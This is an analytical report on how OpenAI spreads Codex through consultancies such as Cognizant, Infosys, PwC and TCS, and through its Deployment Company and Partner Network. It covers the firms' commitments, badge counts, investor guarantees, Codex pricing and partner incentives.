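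CGI calls this approach "Client Zero", meaning that it tries a product itself before advising anyone else. Tara McGeehan, who runs its British and Australian operations, said that "we learn the hard lessons first, so our clients don't have to". OpenAI gave all the firms the same task in April as their second job, and CGI said it had worked this way for several years. CGI also said it has more than 150 technology partners and stays independent when choosing products for a client, so a client might end up with a coding agent other than Codex.

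The 21 April agreement added Codex. Under it, CGI joined a group of partners with early access to OpenAI's latest capabilities, including new Codex launches (CGI, 2026). This gives CGI time to test new features before clients ask about them. CGI also planned more training bootcamps for its teams, along with regional and global innovation programs, but did not say how many bootcamps or places it would offer.

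CGI reported that "tens of thousands" of its engineers, experts and consultants were using OpenAI technologies, "including Codex". If that means at least 20,000 people, it is at least 21% of CGI's 94,000 staff. In January, CGI was still planning to give tens of thousands of people ChatGPT Enterprise, so it seems to have moved quickly, although some of them may have had access from the British trial. The figure doesn't show how many of them use Codex, because it includes people who use ChatGPT just to tidy up a report.

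CGI's software engineers used Codex first, followed by staff in a range of other roles. CGI wants its clients to expand their use in the same way, so that people in every role can design and build digital tools by describing them in ordinary language. CGI was working with clients in government, public safety and business, but didn't name them or say which systems were in production.

When OpenAI listed its Codex consultancies again on 22 May, it named every one of the seven except CGI. The omission probably means little, because OpenAI introduced the list with "including". OpenAI's partner directory lists CGI as an Advanced Partner with a "Trusted Enterprise Deployment Award" from the 2026 summit.

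### Cognizant

Cognizant has published more numbers than most of the others, and readers can follow its work with OpenAI from April to October. In April, Cognizant (2026) said it was building Codex into the work of its Software Engineering Group and aimed to make it a standard part of how the company produces software. It gave no target date or number of engineers. Rajesh Varrier, who heads its operations, said Codex would write, restructure, test and document code, leaving engineers more time for decisions that need human judgment.

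Cognizant's engineers were already using Codex on client projects to develop AI models and agents, restructure code and modernize legacy systems. Cognizant said this work showed that Codex can help speed up delivery, improve code and reduce the cost and risk of large modernization programs. The company didn't name a client or give a measurement for any of these claims.

The claim about risk is the most interesting for a bank or an insurer. Cognizant said such programs have often stalled for years because they are complex, carry regulatory risk, and depend on knowledge that only a few long-serving employees have. Codex could help with the last problem by explaining what old code does. But Codex was only a year old in April, so nobody had yet used it for an entire multi-year program.

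Three further announcements followed in July.

- On 2 July, Cognizant (2026) offered a security service with OpenAI. After AI has found possible flaws in a large codebase, Cognizant's staff work out which are real, then write and test a fix and install it before an attacker can use the flaw. The company mentioned more than 5,000 security professionals, which is the size of its whole security practice.
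- On 9 July, Cognizant (2026) announced that it would build up to 5,000 "Frontier Certified Engineers" and 10,000 "Frontier Business Operators". They would come from a wider group of 40,000 people in certification programs for GitHub Copilot, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as well as Codex.
- On 30 July, Cognizant (2026) reported that 10,000 employees had taken part in a Codex hackathon, an event where people build software in a short time, in six Indian cities.

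The hackathon is the clearest case of completed work, since it had already taken place when Cognizant reported it. Participants attended OpenAI classes, worked with mentors and showed their ideas to business and technology managers. Cognizant wanted to raise total participation to more than 50,000 "in the coming months" and have more employees earn Codex badges by completing OpenAI training in a subject.

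Colleen Kapase, who runs partnerships at OpenAI, called the event a first step towards practical solutions for customers. That seems fair, since the participants were building new things rather than changing a client's existing code. Cognizant's announcement didn't say what happened to the projects. Cognizant had held a larger event the year before, using various AI coding tools, which produced more than 30,000 prototypes and set a world record. It would be useful to know how many of those prototypes are still in use.

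On 30 October, Cognizant announced a group of more than 25,000 people for its work with OpenAI. Rediff's *Cognizant Forms OpenAI Frontier Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026) reported that the group would deliver OpenAI's products, including Codex and ChatGPT, to clients. It would start with software engineering using Codex, the modernization of old applications, and AI agents for customer service. More than 21,000 Cognizant employees had already earned over 40,000 OpenAI badges.

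The badge holders have about 1.9 badges each on average, so a typical one has finished training in one or two subjects. Even if every badge holder is in the group, around 4,000 of its members have no badge. The badges cover OpenAI's products in general, so the number of people with Codex training could be well below 21,000.

Cognizant described the 25,000 as "aligned to" delivering OpenAI products, so they may also do other work. On 10 November, Cognizant (2026) announced a group of the same size for Claude and may have counted some people in both. EconoTimes' *Cognizant Organizes OpenAI Delivery Group of More Than 25,000 Professionals* (2026) noted that the company gave no budget, revenue target or schedule for client deployments.

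According to EconoTimes, the work behind the announcement includes Cognizant's Application Modernizer, a tool that examines software on mainframes, the large central computers that many banks still use, and produces new code designed to run in the cloud. Engineers are to review every consequential decision. Cognizant cited modernization work for more than 500 clients, but that total may well include older projects that didn't involve Codex.

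Another example was an assistant that combines search, writing, translation and approvals for an unnamed drug company. Cognizant gave no usage or performance figures for it. Cognizant's own sales and customer success teams use an OpenAI-based tool to find new business. This fits OpenAI's plan to have the consultancies try its products first, but a client can't learn much from it about using Codex on a mainframe.

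### Infosys

Infosys (2026) announced its collaboration on 22 April, a day after OpenAI's launch. The Indian firm, which has more than 325,000 employees, said it would combine Codex with Topaz Fabric, its suite of AI agent services. Early work would focus on software engineering, e-commerce, modernizing legacy systems and automating DevOps, the routine work of testing, releasing and running software.

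Codex can change a program and test the result, but a company also needs a way to choose the task, pass the change to the right people and release it. Infosys would cover those steps with workflow automation, ready-made agents and its rules for governance. For a retailer whose checkout page rejects some addresses, the combination might work like this:

1. An Infosys agent sorts customer complaints and finds that forty of them describe the same fault.
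2. It passes the fault to Codex, which reproduces it, changes the code and runs the tests.
3. The workflow system sends the change to an engineer, who approves it or sends it back.
4. Another agent releases the approved change and checks whether the complaints stop.

This example is invented, and Infosys published no technical description of how the two products connect. If they connect this way, the client gets one system from one supplier but becomes more dependent on Infosys, because ticket handling and approvals run through its software.

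OpenAI may be easier to replace at Infosys, which calls its design "poly-AI". The name suggests that it can use more than one company's models. *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reported in October that chief executive Salil Parekh presented Infosys as a firm that works with many model developers, open and closed. Infosys gave its AI income across all of them as a single figure, so that quarter's results didn't show how much came from its work with Codex.

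Nearly everything in Infosys's April announcement is an aim. Infosys wrote that the collaboration "is designed to" improve productivity and shorten the time it takes to release new software. It didn't name any clients, give a number of Codex users, or describe its own use of Codex, though OpenAI said all seven firms were using it. In a standard legal notice at the end, Infosys wrote that actual results may differ from its forward-looking statements and that it doesn't commit to updating them.

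### PwC

Unlike the other six consultancies, PwC is better known for auditing and tax advice than for maintaining software. Its partnership with OpenAI began in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI to Test Agentic AI Finance Tools In-House With PwC’s Help* (2026).

PwC's Codex offer also has a different emphasis. On its web page about the partnership, PwC describes "domain experts", people who know a subject but may not be programmers, building their own applications with Codex. A tax specialist could build a tool to compare invoices with customs records without waiting for the software department. PwC says this reduces reliance on traditional development and gets clients results sooner.

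It also makes review difficult. The tax specialist can tell whether the tool handles a given invoice correctly, but probably can't tell whether it stores the records safely. Someone also has to maintain the tool when the specialist changes jobs. PwC includes engineering teams in the offer and says clients' staff will supervise AI agents and stay accountable for the results. It doesn't explain on that page how those staff would check code they can't read.

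PwC proposes connecting OpenAI's technology to clients' older systems, such as SAP business software, Guidewire insurance software and core banking systems, while leaving the existing infrastructure in place. Cognizant's Application Modernizer instead replaces old code with new code. PwC's approach is probably quicker and less risky at first, but the client still has the old system. PwC also sells a starter pack for ChatGPT Enterprise that combines licences, risk assessments, workshops and setup help. PwC promises to have clients using the product within weeks.

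Its announcements after April were mostly about other kinds of work:

- In May, PwC (2026) said it was building AI agents with OpenAI for finance departments, to handle tasks from forecasting and payments to tax and closing the accounts. OpenAI's own finance staff would test them. Bloomberg Government reported that the two companies didn't disclose the financial terms.
- On 9 July, PwC (2026) expanded its security services with OpenAI. PwC's web page shows that these use Codex Security, along with OpenAI's models for cyber defense, to find flaws and speed up repairs.
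- On 15 July, PwC (2026) launched customer service agents developed with OpenAI.

OpenAI is the test customer in the finance project, which should give PwC direct experience of what goes wrong when agents handle real accounts. However, OpenAI's finance staff are probably more patient with AI than those at most companies.

PwC calls itself a named launch partner for Codex, but doesn't say on its web page how many of its staff use Codex or have trained on it. By contrast, PwC (2026) promised in May to train and certify 30,000 people on Claude, a competing product. In its partner directory, OpenAI ranks PwC as an Advanced Partner, like CGI, and lists a "Trusted AI Innovation Award".

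### TCS and the Tata agreement

TCS is part of the Tata Group, one of India's largest business groups. Its role in the Codex launch followed a much broader partnership between the group and OpenAI, announced on 19 February 2026, that covered office software, coding, joint sales, a data center and training for young people (Tata Group, 2026).

TCS would use Codex "to boost software engineering outcomes", but the one sentence about Codex gave no date or number of engineers. TCS and OpenAI would also build AI agents for particular industries, and TCS would install and expand OpenAI's products for customers in India and elsewhere. TCS thus took on both of the jobs that OpenAI would give the seven firms two months later, in April.

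Reports conflict on how many Tata employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise. Tata's own announcement said "several thousand" across the group. On the same day, *OpenAI partners with TCS on AI deployment* (Padmanabhan, 2026) reported a rollout over the coming years, beginning with "hundreds of thousands" of TCS staff.

Neither account says so, but both figures could be true if several thousand people got access first and the larger number was a plan for later years. Tata's figure is the safer one to treat as a promise, since it comes from the company that would have to carry it out. Both figures are for ChatGPT Enterprise, so neither is the number of TCS programmers who would use Codex. On that point, Padmanabhan reported only that TCS intended to use Codex to standardize software development across its teams. TCS would also be the first organization outside the United States to take part in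 OpenAI's certification program.

The data center is the most definite part of the deal. Tata wrote that OpenAI and HyperVault, a business that TCS set up in 2025, "have agreed" to a multi-year partnership, which is firmer language than it used for Codex. HyperVault would develop computing infrastructure in India with an initial power capacity of 100 megawatts and an option to expand to 1 gigawatt. Only the first 100 megawatts look like a commitment, because an option can lapse.

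According to Padmanabhan, OpenAI would be HyperVault's first customer. TCS would therefore supply OpenAI with computing capacity, as well as using its products and helping to sell them. This would give both companies a reason to stay on good terms even if TCS's clients are slow to adopt Codex.

Under the agreement, TCS and the OpenAI Foundation also planned to train young Indians in AI and develop toolkits for charities, aiming to improve the livelihoods of at least one million young people. Tata didn't say how it would measure improvement.

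### How the firms compare

The table lists separately what each firm said it would do under its agreements, its looser aims, and work that it or OpenAI reported as finished or in progress. OpenAI says all seven firms also use Codex internally.

| Firm | Undertakings | Stated aims | Reported as done or in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | ChatGPT Enterprise for tens of thousands of staff | Most people trained through OpenAI Certifications | Prototypes and workflow redesign with Codex |
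| Capgemini | A delivery team of OpenAI-certified staff for Frontier | Products for particular industries | Investment in the OpenAI Deployment Company |
| CGI | ChatGPT Enterprise for tens of thousands of staff | More bootcamps, training and joint sales | Tens of thousands of staff using OpenAI's tools, with no separate count for Codex |
| Cognizant | Codex in the work of its Software Engineering Group | Codex as a standard tool; over 50,000 hackathon participants | 10,000 hackathon participants; a group of over 25,000; over 21,000 staff with badges |
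| Infosys | Codex combined with Topaz Fabric | Faster and more productive software development for clients | No client or result given in its April announcement |
| PwC | Finance agents developed with OpenAI | Applications built by clients' own experts | Customer service agents launched; Codex services on sale |
| TCS | 100 megawatts of computing capacity; ChatGPT Enterprise for several thousand Tata employees | Expansion to 1 gigawatt; agents for particular industries | No completed work given in the February announcement |

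The numbers in this table are a poor basis for ranking the firms, because they don't measure how many engineers have put a change written by Codex into a working bank system. A ChatGPT Enterprise licence gives someone access, a badge means that they finished a course, and membership of a group may exist only on an organization chart.

The number of production deployments would be a better basis for comparison. CGI, Cognizant and Infosys each published an announcement about Codex in April, but none named a client using it in production. OpenAI lists some customer results on its page for partner firms. The retailer Target cut the handling time of its service center assistant by 80%, Norwegian Cruise Line raised the value of its bookings by 16%, and the medical booking company Docplanner turned 23% more inquiries into scheduled visits. All three are in customer service or sales, and OpenAI doesn't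 say there which partners worked on them or whether Codex was used.

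## How OpenAI expanded its deployment staff and partner program

On 11 May 2026, three weeks after naming the seven consultancies, OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which sends forward deployed engineers into other companies to build AI systems. The new business competes with the consultancies for some of the same work. In June, OpenAI announced the OpenAI Partner Network, a program for firms that sell and install its products. OpenAI was asking outside firms to train engineers while also adding its own.

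### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI owns most of the Deployment Company and controls it. The new company started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, and it can use the money to grow and buy other firms.

OpenAI named 15 of the 19 investors. TPG, a private equity firm, leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. Private equity firms buy companies, try to make them more profitable and then sell them, so they can recommend a supplier to many businesses at once. OpenAI said its investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The other named investors include the Spanish bank BBVA, Goldman Sachs and three consultancies: Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey.

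To have staff from the start, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 forward deployed engineers and deployment specialists. The two companies had worked closely since Tomoro began in 2023, and several of Tomoro's founders came from OpenAI or had worked with its commercial team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*. Tomoro's clients include the supermarket chain Tesco, the games company Supercell and Virgin Atlantic, which OpenAI also cites as an example of a Codex customer.

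In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring its number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. OpenAI didn't disclose the price of either firm. Northslope's founders came from Palantir, the data analysis company that did most to shape the job of forward deployed engineer. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) reports that Palantir had more of these engineers than software engineers until 2016. Orosz describes them as alternating between a customer's teams and the supplier's product teams, which should help the supplier learn where its product fails in practice.

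OpenAI also planned to lend the new Deployment Company some of its forward deployed engineers, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July. The new company was still choosing its first customers at the time and planned to favor companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time.

### From a diagnosis to a working system

OpenAI has described a typical engagement in outline. Applied to an insurer (an invented example), it might run as follows:

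1. The engineers look for the places where AI could create the most value. They find that staff who handle car claims spend much of their week asking customers for missing documents.
2. The insurer's leaders and the claims teams choose a small number of workflows to start with, including this one.
3. The engineers design and build a system inside the company and connect OpenAI's models to its data, tools and controls. The system reads each claim, compares it with the policy and asks for whatever is missing. A person still approves the payment.
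4. The engineers test the system and put it into daily use.

BBVA says its own team had spent months on an application for analyzing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer helped it start again with a different design. The new version included AI agents that check the output of other agents. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%, according to 赵.

If accuracy means the share of analyses that are right, the number of wrong ones in every 1,000 fell from more than 400 to 200. That's a big improvement, though a bank would still want a person to check the results before lending money based on them. The project is weak evidence about the Deployment Company, because BBVA is an investor in it and the engineer came from OpenAI's earlier program.

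The head of that earlier program, Colin Jarvis, said its projects last several months to several years. A customer usually gets one to five engineers.

Codex Labs mainly offers training, whereas the Deployment Company's engineers are supposed to stay until a system works. Codex Labs specialists might show the insurer's programmers how to have Codex write missing tests for the claims software, but the programmers then have to do the work themselves. If they go back to their old habits, the insurer has nothing new in production.

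Codex Labs teaches people to use a coding agent, while the Deployment Company can use any of OpenAI's models and mostly describes its work in terms of business processes. The Deployment Company's engineers may well write code with Codex, but the customer buys the finished system.

If outsiders build that system, the insurer's staff may not know how to change it after the engineers leave, and OpenAI would be harder to replace. Matt Kropp of BCG's AI unit said in Reuters' *OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026) that a company finds it much harder to switch to a competitor once its systems include a customized model. A lab instead leaves the customer with skills, some of which would transfer to another coding agent.

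### The reported guarantee to investors

On the day of the launch, Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that investors in the Deployment Company get a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the guaranteed return or the cap.

Other reporting supports the guarantee. Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported in March that OpenAI was offering private equity firms a minimum return of 17.5%. OpenAI declined to comment. In April, Quartz (2026) relayed a Financial Times report with the same percentage. The sources are unnamed, but the figure is probably right, because several news organizations reported it over about seven weeks and it didn't change.

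The reports differ on what the percentage means, though. In Axios' *Why private equity is making deals with the AI giants* (2026), investors can leave after five years "with a 17.5% gain guaranteed by OpenAI". That sounds like a single gain for the whole period. Quartz and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* both describe 17.5% a year for five years. On an investment of $4 billion, the difference is large:

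- a single gain of 17.5%: $4 billion × 1.175 = $4.7 billion
- 17.5% a year, compounded: $4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $9.0 billion

The annual version is much more likely. A single gain of 17.5% over five years works out at about 3.3% a year, which would attract few private equity firms. Reuters also described the offered return as significantly higher than that of typical preferred instruments, which pay out ahead of ordinary shares. The $9.0 billion figure is still rough because it assumes that the guarantee compounds and covers the whole $4 billion. The consultancies that invested may have different terms from TPG's.

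At least two private equity firms stayed out of both OpenAI's venture and a similar one from Anthropic, according to Reuters. One was Thoma Bravo. Its managing partner questioned the long-term profits, and many of its companies were already using AI tools. Other investors pointed out that large private equity firms could already deal directly with OpenAI without investing.

If the guarantee is annual, the Deployment Company has to produce a gain of around $5 billion in five years, or OpenAI may have to make up the difference. OpenAI was also putting in $500 million of its own, with an option to add $1 billion. It therefore has a strong financial reason to get the Deployment Company profitable work, including work that a consultancy partner might have done.

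### The OpenAI Partner Network

OpenAI (2026) announced the Partner Network on 14 June and opened it in July. Unlike the April partnerships, the network is for firms of many sizes. OpenAI initially put $150 million into it.

Member firms belong to one of three tiers: Select, Advanced or Elite. In CRN's *OpenAI Unveils Partner Program, $150M Investment; Channel Chief Sees ‘Massive Opportunity’ Ahead*, Colleen Kapase, who runs the program, said that to move up, a firm first has to earn a specialization. This is OpenAI's recognition that the firm has expertise in one area, such as Codex, cybersecurity or AI agents. OpenAI then looks at how many sales the firm is pursuing jointly with OpenAI and how many projects it has delivered.

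For a company that wants help with Codex, the specialization is probably a better guide than the tier. A firm could reach the Advanced tier through ChatGPT projects with little experience restructuring old code. The tiers also reward selling, which is more useful to OpenAI than to the customer. Kapase said OpenAI would "probably" get to customer satisfaction data over time, so in June a firm could apparently move up a tier without evidence that its customers were happy.

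In November, OpenAI added 18 "competencies", four for product areas and the rest for industries. Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Channel Chief*, quotes Kapase as saying that they help customers and OpenAI's sales staff see each partner's expertise. This should help a hospital, for instance, if its main worry is whether a supplier understands medical records.

The network had about 2,500 partners by 18 November, four months after it opened (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Partner Network Hits 2,500 Partners And 300K Badges*). Kapase had said in June that OpenAI was looking for quality over quantity. That goal is compatible with the rapid growth if most of the partners are in the lowest tier, but customers can't learn much from a partner logo alone.

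Many of the new members are far smaller than Accenture or Infosys. In October, Sugue (2026) reported in *Enlighten Designs named OpenAI Select Partner in NZ* that Enlighten Designs, a software firm in Hamilton, New Zealand, had joined the Select tier. The firm dates from 1998, and its clients include local government, schools and energy companies. Customers like these may never hire a global systems integrator. Eliza, the firm that advertised the public Codex Lab in San Francisco, is another small member. Its chief executive, Stephen Garden, told Haranas that the firm had signed about 50 clients in 2026 and was working on another 100 with OpenAI.

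The $150 million is modest for a group this size. Divided equally among the 2,500 partners, it would give each $60,000, which might pay for a few trials. The Deployment Company has more than 26 times the $150 million total, but the two budgets aren't directly comparable because the company also has to buy firms and pay engineers for years. Kapase told Haranas that the network would get more funding in 2027.

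### Training partners to work like OpenAI's engineers

OpenAI is also piloting Forward Deployed Experts, a program that trains partners' staff to work alongside OpenAI's forward deployed engineers. Participants learn OpenAI's methods and see how earlier projects went. Kapase described the program to CRN as the highest level of training for partners. OpenAI's engineers teach it at the company's headquarters, and participants must pass case studies based on real work.

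OpenAI said in its announcement that the pilot was for a set of founding partners. CRN's *OpenAI’s New Partner Network* reported that only Elite partners could take part, while Kapase said that the training would be a requirement for becoming Elite. Together, these conditions would make it hard for a firm that isn't already Elite to qualify. OpenAI may have given the founding partners Elite status and access to the pilot at the same time, but other firms would then need another way in.

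The pilot would help with Codex projects that a workshop can't finish. Suppose a bank has to get Codex working with a code repository on its own servers and an old test system that nobody fully understands. A partner's engineer who has trained with OpenAI could do most of the work and would know whom to ask when Codex behaves unexpectedly. The engineer could also stay for years, which OpenAI's own engineers are less likely to do.

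### The IBM agreement

On 13 August, IBM and OpenAI announced that IBM would join the Partner Network. IBM will put Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's models into IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform its consultants use. It will also set up a dedicated OpenAI practice and have thousands of consultants and engineers certified (Greiner, 2026, *IBM partners with OpenAI to drive enterprise AI deployment*).

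OpenAI and IBM plan to work on modernizing old applications, among other things. IBM makes the mainframes that much of the old software runs on, so its staff probably know these systems better than most integrators do. But a client who wants to leave mainframes altogether might wonder how keen IBM will be to help.

The agreement is otherwise much like those from April, with a practice, certified staff and products for particular industries. Mark Tauschek, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Greiner that such deals were becoming "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. He expected companies to choose a consultancy that works with the AI supplier they already prefer. If he's right, the IBM agreement makes it easier for IBM's clients to buy Codex but won't lead many of them to choose it over another agent.

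### 300,000 people or 300,000 badges

In June, OpenAI said it aimed to "train and enable 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026". Kapase described the goal to CRN as certifying "300,000 individuals".

By November the goal had become 300,000 badges. Haranas reported that partners had earned nearly that many, and Kapase said they would "blow through" the goal that month. But one person can earn several badges, since OpenAI offers about 15 kinds, including ones for training on agents, cybersecurity and ChatGPT.

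The number of badge holders is the number of badges divided by the average number each person holds. Cognizant's badge holders had about 1.9 each at the end of October. The table shows how many people would hold 300,000 badges at that rate and at some others.

| Average badges per person | People with at least one badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 1.9 (as at Cognizant) | about 158,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 |
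| 15 (every kind) | 20,000 |

The top and bottom rows are unrealistic limits. Cognizant's rate is a reasonable guess for the other partners, partly because Cognizant holds about 13% of all the badges. If its rate is typical, OpenAI had reached a little over half of its June goal when it celebrated meeting it. At that rate, partners would need about 570,000 badges to get to 300,000 people.

Small firms could have more badges per employee, since each employee has to cover more subjects. Eliza had earned roughly 500 badges in the months since the program began. A company with a few hundred employees can only reach that number if much of the staff takes part or some people earn several.

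Even 158,000 people would be a lot to train in half a year, but it's less clear what they can do. Some badges are for sales and others are technical, so a person may have one without having installed Codex in a client's system. The badges also go out of date quickly. Kapase said in June that OpenAI was releasing major models every six weeks and that partners could no longer rely on a January certification for the rest of the year. At that rate, a consultant who earned a badge in mid-July would have been about three releases behind by the end of November.

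OpenAI could clear up most of this by publishing how many people have a badge and how many have one in Codex. For a customer, it is more useful to know who will work on the project and whether they have done this kind of work before.

### Where Codex Labs fits

OpenAI didn't mention Codex Labs when it announced the Deployment Company or the Partner Network. But it promoted the labs on 22 May, eleven days after the Deployment Company's launch, so the new company hadn't simply replaced them.

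Codex Labs is most clearly linked to the Partner Network, where OpenAI now trains and certifies the partners that may help run labs. Eliza, for example, sent its engineering team to a forward deployed engineering boot camp with OpenAI in November. A company that asks for a lab could therefore meet the consultancy that later offers to install Codex.

A customer could use the services in sequence. A lab would teach a few teams to use Codex, a partner with a Codex specialization would introduce it to the rest of the company, and the Deployment Company would build a larger system if the customer wanted one. This would make commercial sense, but it is an inference from what each service offers. OpenAI doesn't describe such a sequence in its two announcements or explain who decides when a customer moves from one service to another.

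The decision about who runs the lab is worth a lot of money because whoever runs it sees the customer's code, hears which projects have stalled and gets to know the managers who can pay for help. If OpenAI's specialists run it, they could recommend a partner or the Deployment Company.

### Competition with the partners

OpenAI's partners already offer much of what the Deployment Company sells. In the Frontier Alliances, Accenture and Capgemini also connect OpenAI's technology to clients' systems, work that Fortune (2026) described as extending to data architecture and cloud infrastructure. The Deployment Company's initial diagnosis resembles the advice that McKinsey and BCG give in the alliances.

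OpenAI has some advantages in this competition. It says the Deployment Company's engineers can build for where its models are heading, so they may know about a new capability before a partner does. OpenAI also learns much about its partners' clients, because firms have to sell jointly with it to move up a tier. It could use that knowledge to send the best projects to the Deployment Company. These are reasons for partners to be careful, but they don't show that OpenAI has taken a client from anyone. In July, the Deployment Company was still selecting its first customers.

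Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey invested in it anyway. Axios offered two explanations. The kinder one was that the firms would learn more about OpenAI's plans and pass this on to their clients. The other was that OpenAI had persuaded them to "help fund their own disintermediation", or pay for a business that will cut them out.

Capgemini's own explanation is closer to the first. Capgemini (2026) said that the investment would bring its teams closer to OpenAI's research and product development and help it win a larger share of a growing market. It also said that the Deployment Company is intended to "enable, train, and partner with" members of the Frontier Alliances, including Capgemini. Bain & Company said that its private equity clients and the companies they own have priority access to its joint work with the Deployment Company.

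If the Deployment Company takes integration work from Capgemini, Capgemini's stake would also offset a little of the loss by giving it a share of the profit. That share would be small because of the reported cap on profits and the number of other investors. Accenture and BCG, which are also in the Frontier Alliances, aren't among the 15 investors that OpenAI named.

Small partners face a different situation, as Tomoro's history suggests. Tomoro was an independent firm that depended heavily on OpenAI, and The Next Web wrote that uncertainty over whether its people were partners or OpenAI staff had complicated relations with large customers. OpenAI ended the uncertainty by agreeing to buy the firm. The Deployment Company has money to buy more small consultancies, which would benefit their owners but hurt similar firms that then had to compete with them.

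OpenAI says that "no single company can deliver every solution, in every market, for every customer". A rough estimate of the Deployment Company's capacity supports this. If it has 400 engineers and puts three on each project, it can run about 130 projects at once, and each may last a year or more. Its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and OpenAI says that more than a million have adopted its products, so nearly all of them will have to manage alone or hire someone else.

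Consultancies also do work that OpenAI's engineers may not be good at. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, said that AI companies have the technical skill but lack the access to boards and senior executives needed to discuss how a whole business should change. OpenAI replied that it often talks to boards about AI strategy, 赵 reports. Kapase nevertheless made a similar case for partners, telling Haranas that buying licences for ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for office staff, isn't enough to make it useful. Someone has to spend time with the employees, which she called the partners' "superpower".

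OpenAI needs its partners, probably thousands of them, but the argument that it lacks the capacity to do the work itself applies best to mid-sized companies and routine projects. The Deployment Company has only a few hundred engineers and must earn a high return, so it has a strong incentive to choose large customers with difficult, well-paid work. Those are the clients that Accenture and Capgemini would least like to lose.

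## Who pays whom, and how the consultancies' income changes

A company that hires a consultancy to bring in Codex pays OpenAI for the use of Codex and the consultancy for its people's time. The consultancy also buys OpenAI's products for its own staff, and OpenAI covers some of its partners' costs.

Some customers buy through a reseller. PwC UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the firm as the first global reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise licences, so a client can buy both licences and advice from PwC. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells Codex through Bedrock and lets partner firms resell Bedrock. Justin Copie, who heads the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, called Codex on Bedrock "a really important part of this whole AI story" in CRN's *OpenAI’s Inaugural Partner Network Is Officially Live; What Partners Need To Know*. He also described his firm as "model-agnostic", so it can earn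 money from Codex without favouring it over other models.

### What Codex costs

Small companies pay by the seat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*, a Standard seat costs $20 a month on an annual plan or $25 on a monthly one, and includes ChatGPT and a limited amount of Codex use. A Premium seat costs $100 or $125 and allows five times as much use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business general FAQ* gives a maximum of 200 seats for subscriptions started on or after 24 August 2026, so a bank with 5,000 programmers needs an Enterprise contract.

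Enterprise customers either buy a shared pool of credits or pay in dollars for what they use. Both kinds of contract measure Codex use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In November, OpenAI listed these prices per million tokens for two of its models:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

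Cached input is text that OpenAI's servers have already processed. Codex sends its whole history with every query, so this discount makes a large difference. Suppose a task uses 100,000 tokens of new input, 1 million of cached input and 10,000 of output. With GPT-6.2 Sol it costs:

- new input: 0.1 × $2 = $0.20
- cached input: 1 × $0.10 = $0.10
- output: 0.01 × $10 = $0.10

The total is $0.40. Without the discount it would be $2.30.

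Real tasks seem to cost about as much. OpenAI's *Codex rate card* puts a typical task with GPT-6.2 Sol at 2 to 15 credits. Comparing the dollar and credit prices implies that a credit is worth about 4 cents, so the task would cost 8 to 60 cents. OpenAI estimates that Codex costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month, though it says this varies a lot. Fast mode generally doubles the price, and some customers can pay several times the standard rate for an even faster mode.

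A company can overspend without noticing because credit-based Enterprise accounts start with no limit on extra use, according to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*. When the shared pool of credits runs out, people can keep working and OpenAI may bill the company for the excess. An account owner can set a limit, but this is easy to overlook during a pilot, when the bills are small.

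### The offer of two free months

On 13 May 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered two free months of Codex to companies that signed up within 30 days. Less than an hour later, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% until 13 July, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Locked in a Freebie War* (2026).

The detailed terms were narrower than Altman's summary. OpenAI limited the offer to new users at "eligible enterprise accounts", which had to request it from OpenAI's sales team by 12 June. A company with 1,000 existing Codex users would therefore get nothing for those users. OpenAI's *The Codex enterprise promotion is now closed* says that the company stopped accepting new enterprises after "a month of strong demand", but doesn't say how many joined.

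At OpenAI's average cost, two free months would save a customer $200 to $400 per developer, or up to $400,000 for 1,000 new users. That gives a company with its own programmers a good reason to try Codex. The saving matters less to a company that needs a consultancy, because the offer didn't cover the consultancy's fees, which are probably much higher than the Codex bill.

In April, OpenAI had made a smaller offer to teams on the Business plan, giving eligible teams $100 in credits for each new user with a Codex-only seat, up to $500 per team. On 24 June it stopped selling those seats to new Business customers.

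### What OpenAI pays its partners

OpenAI's $150 million partner fund pays for training, marketing and part of the cost of delivering projects, Kapase told CRN. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Partner Incentive Design & Execution Lead*, describes a "$150M+ annual investment" in deployment, which suggests that OpenAI plans to spend at least this much every year. According to the advertisement, partners would submit claims, and OpenAI would check that they qualify, calculate the amount and pay. Global systems integrators, regional consultancies and specialist firms would have different terms.

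The successful applicant would also design the "payout trigger mechanics", the rules for what a partner must achieve to be paid. OpenAI had apparently not settled these rules when it placed the advertisement. If OpenAI pays when a client signs a contract, partners have a reason to sell seats that nobody uses. If it pays according to usage, they have a reason to choose expensive models and long-running tasks. Paying for a system that still works after six months would suit the client better but would be harder for OpenAI to check.

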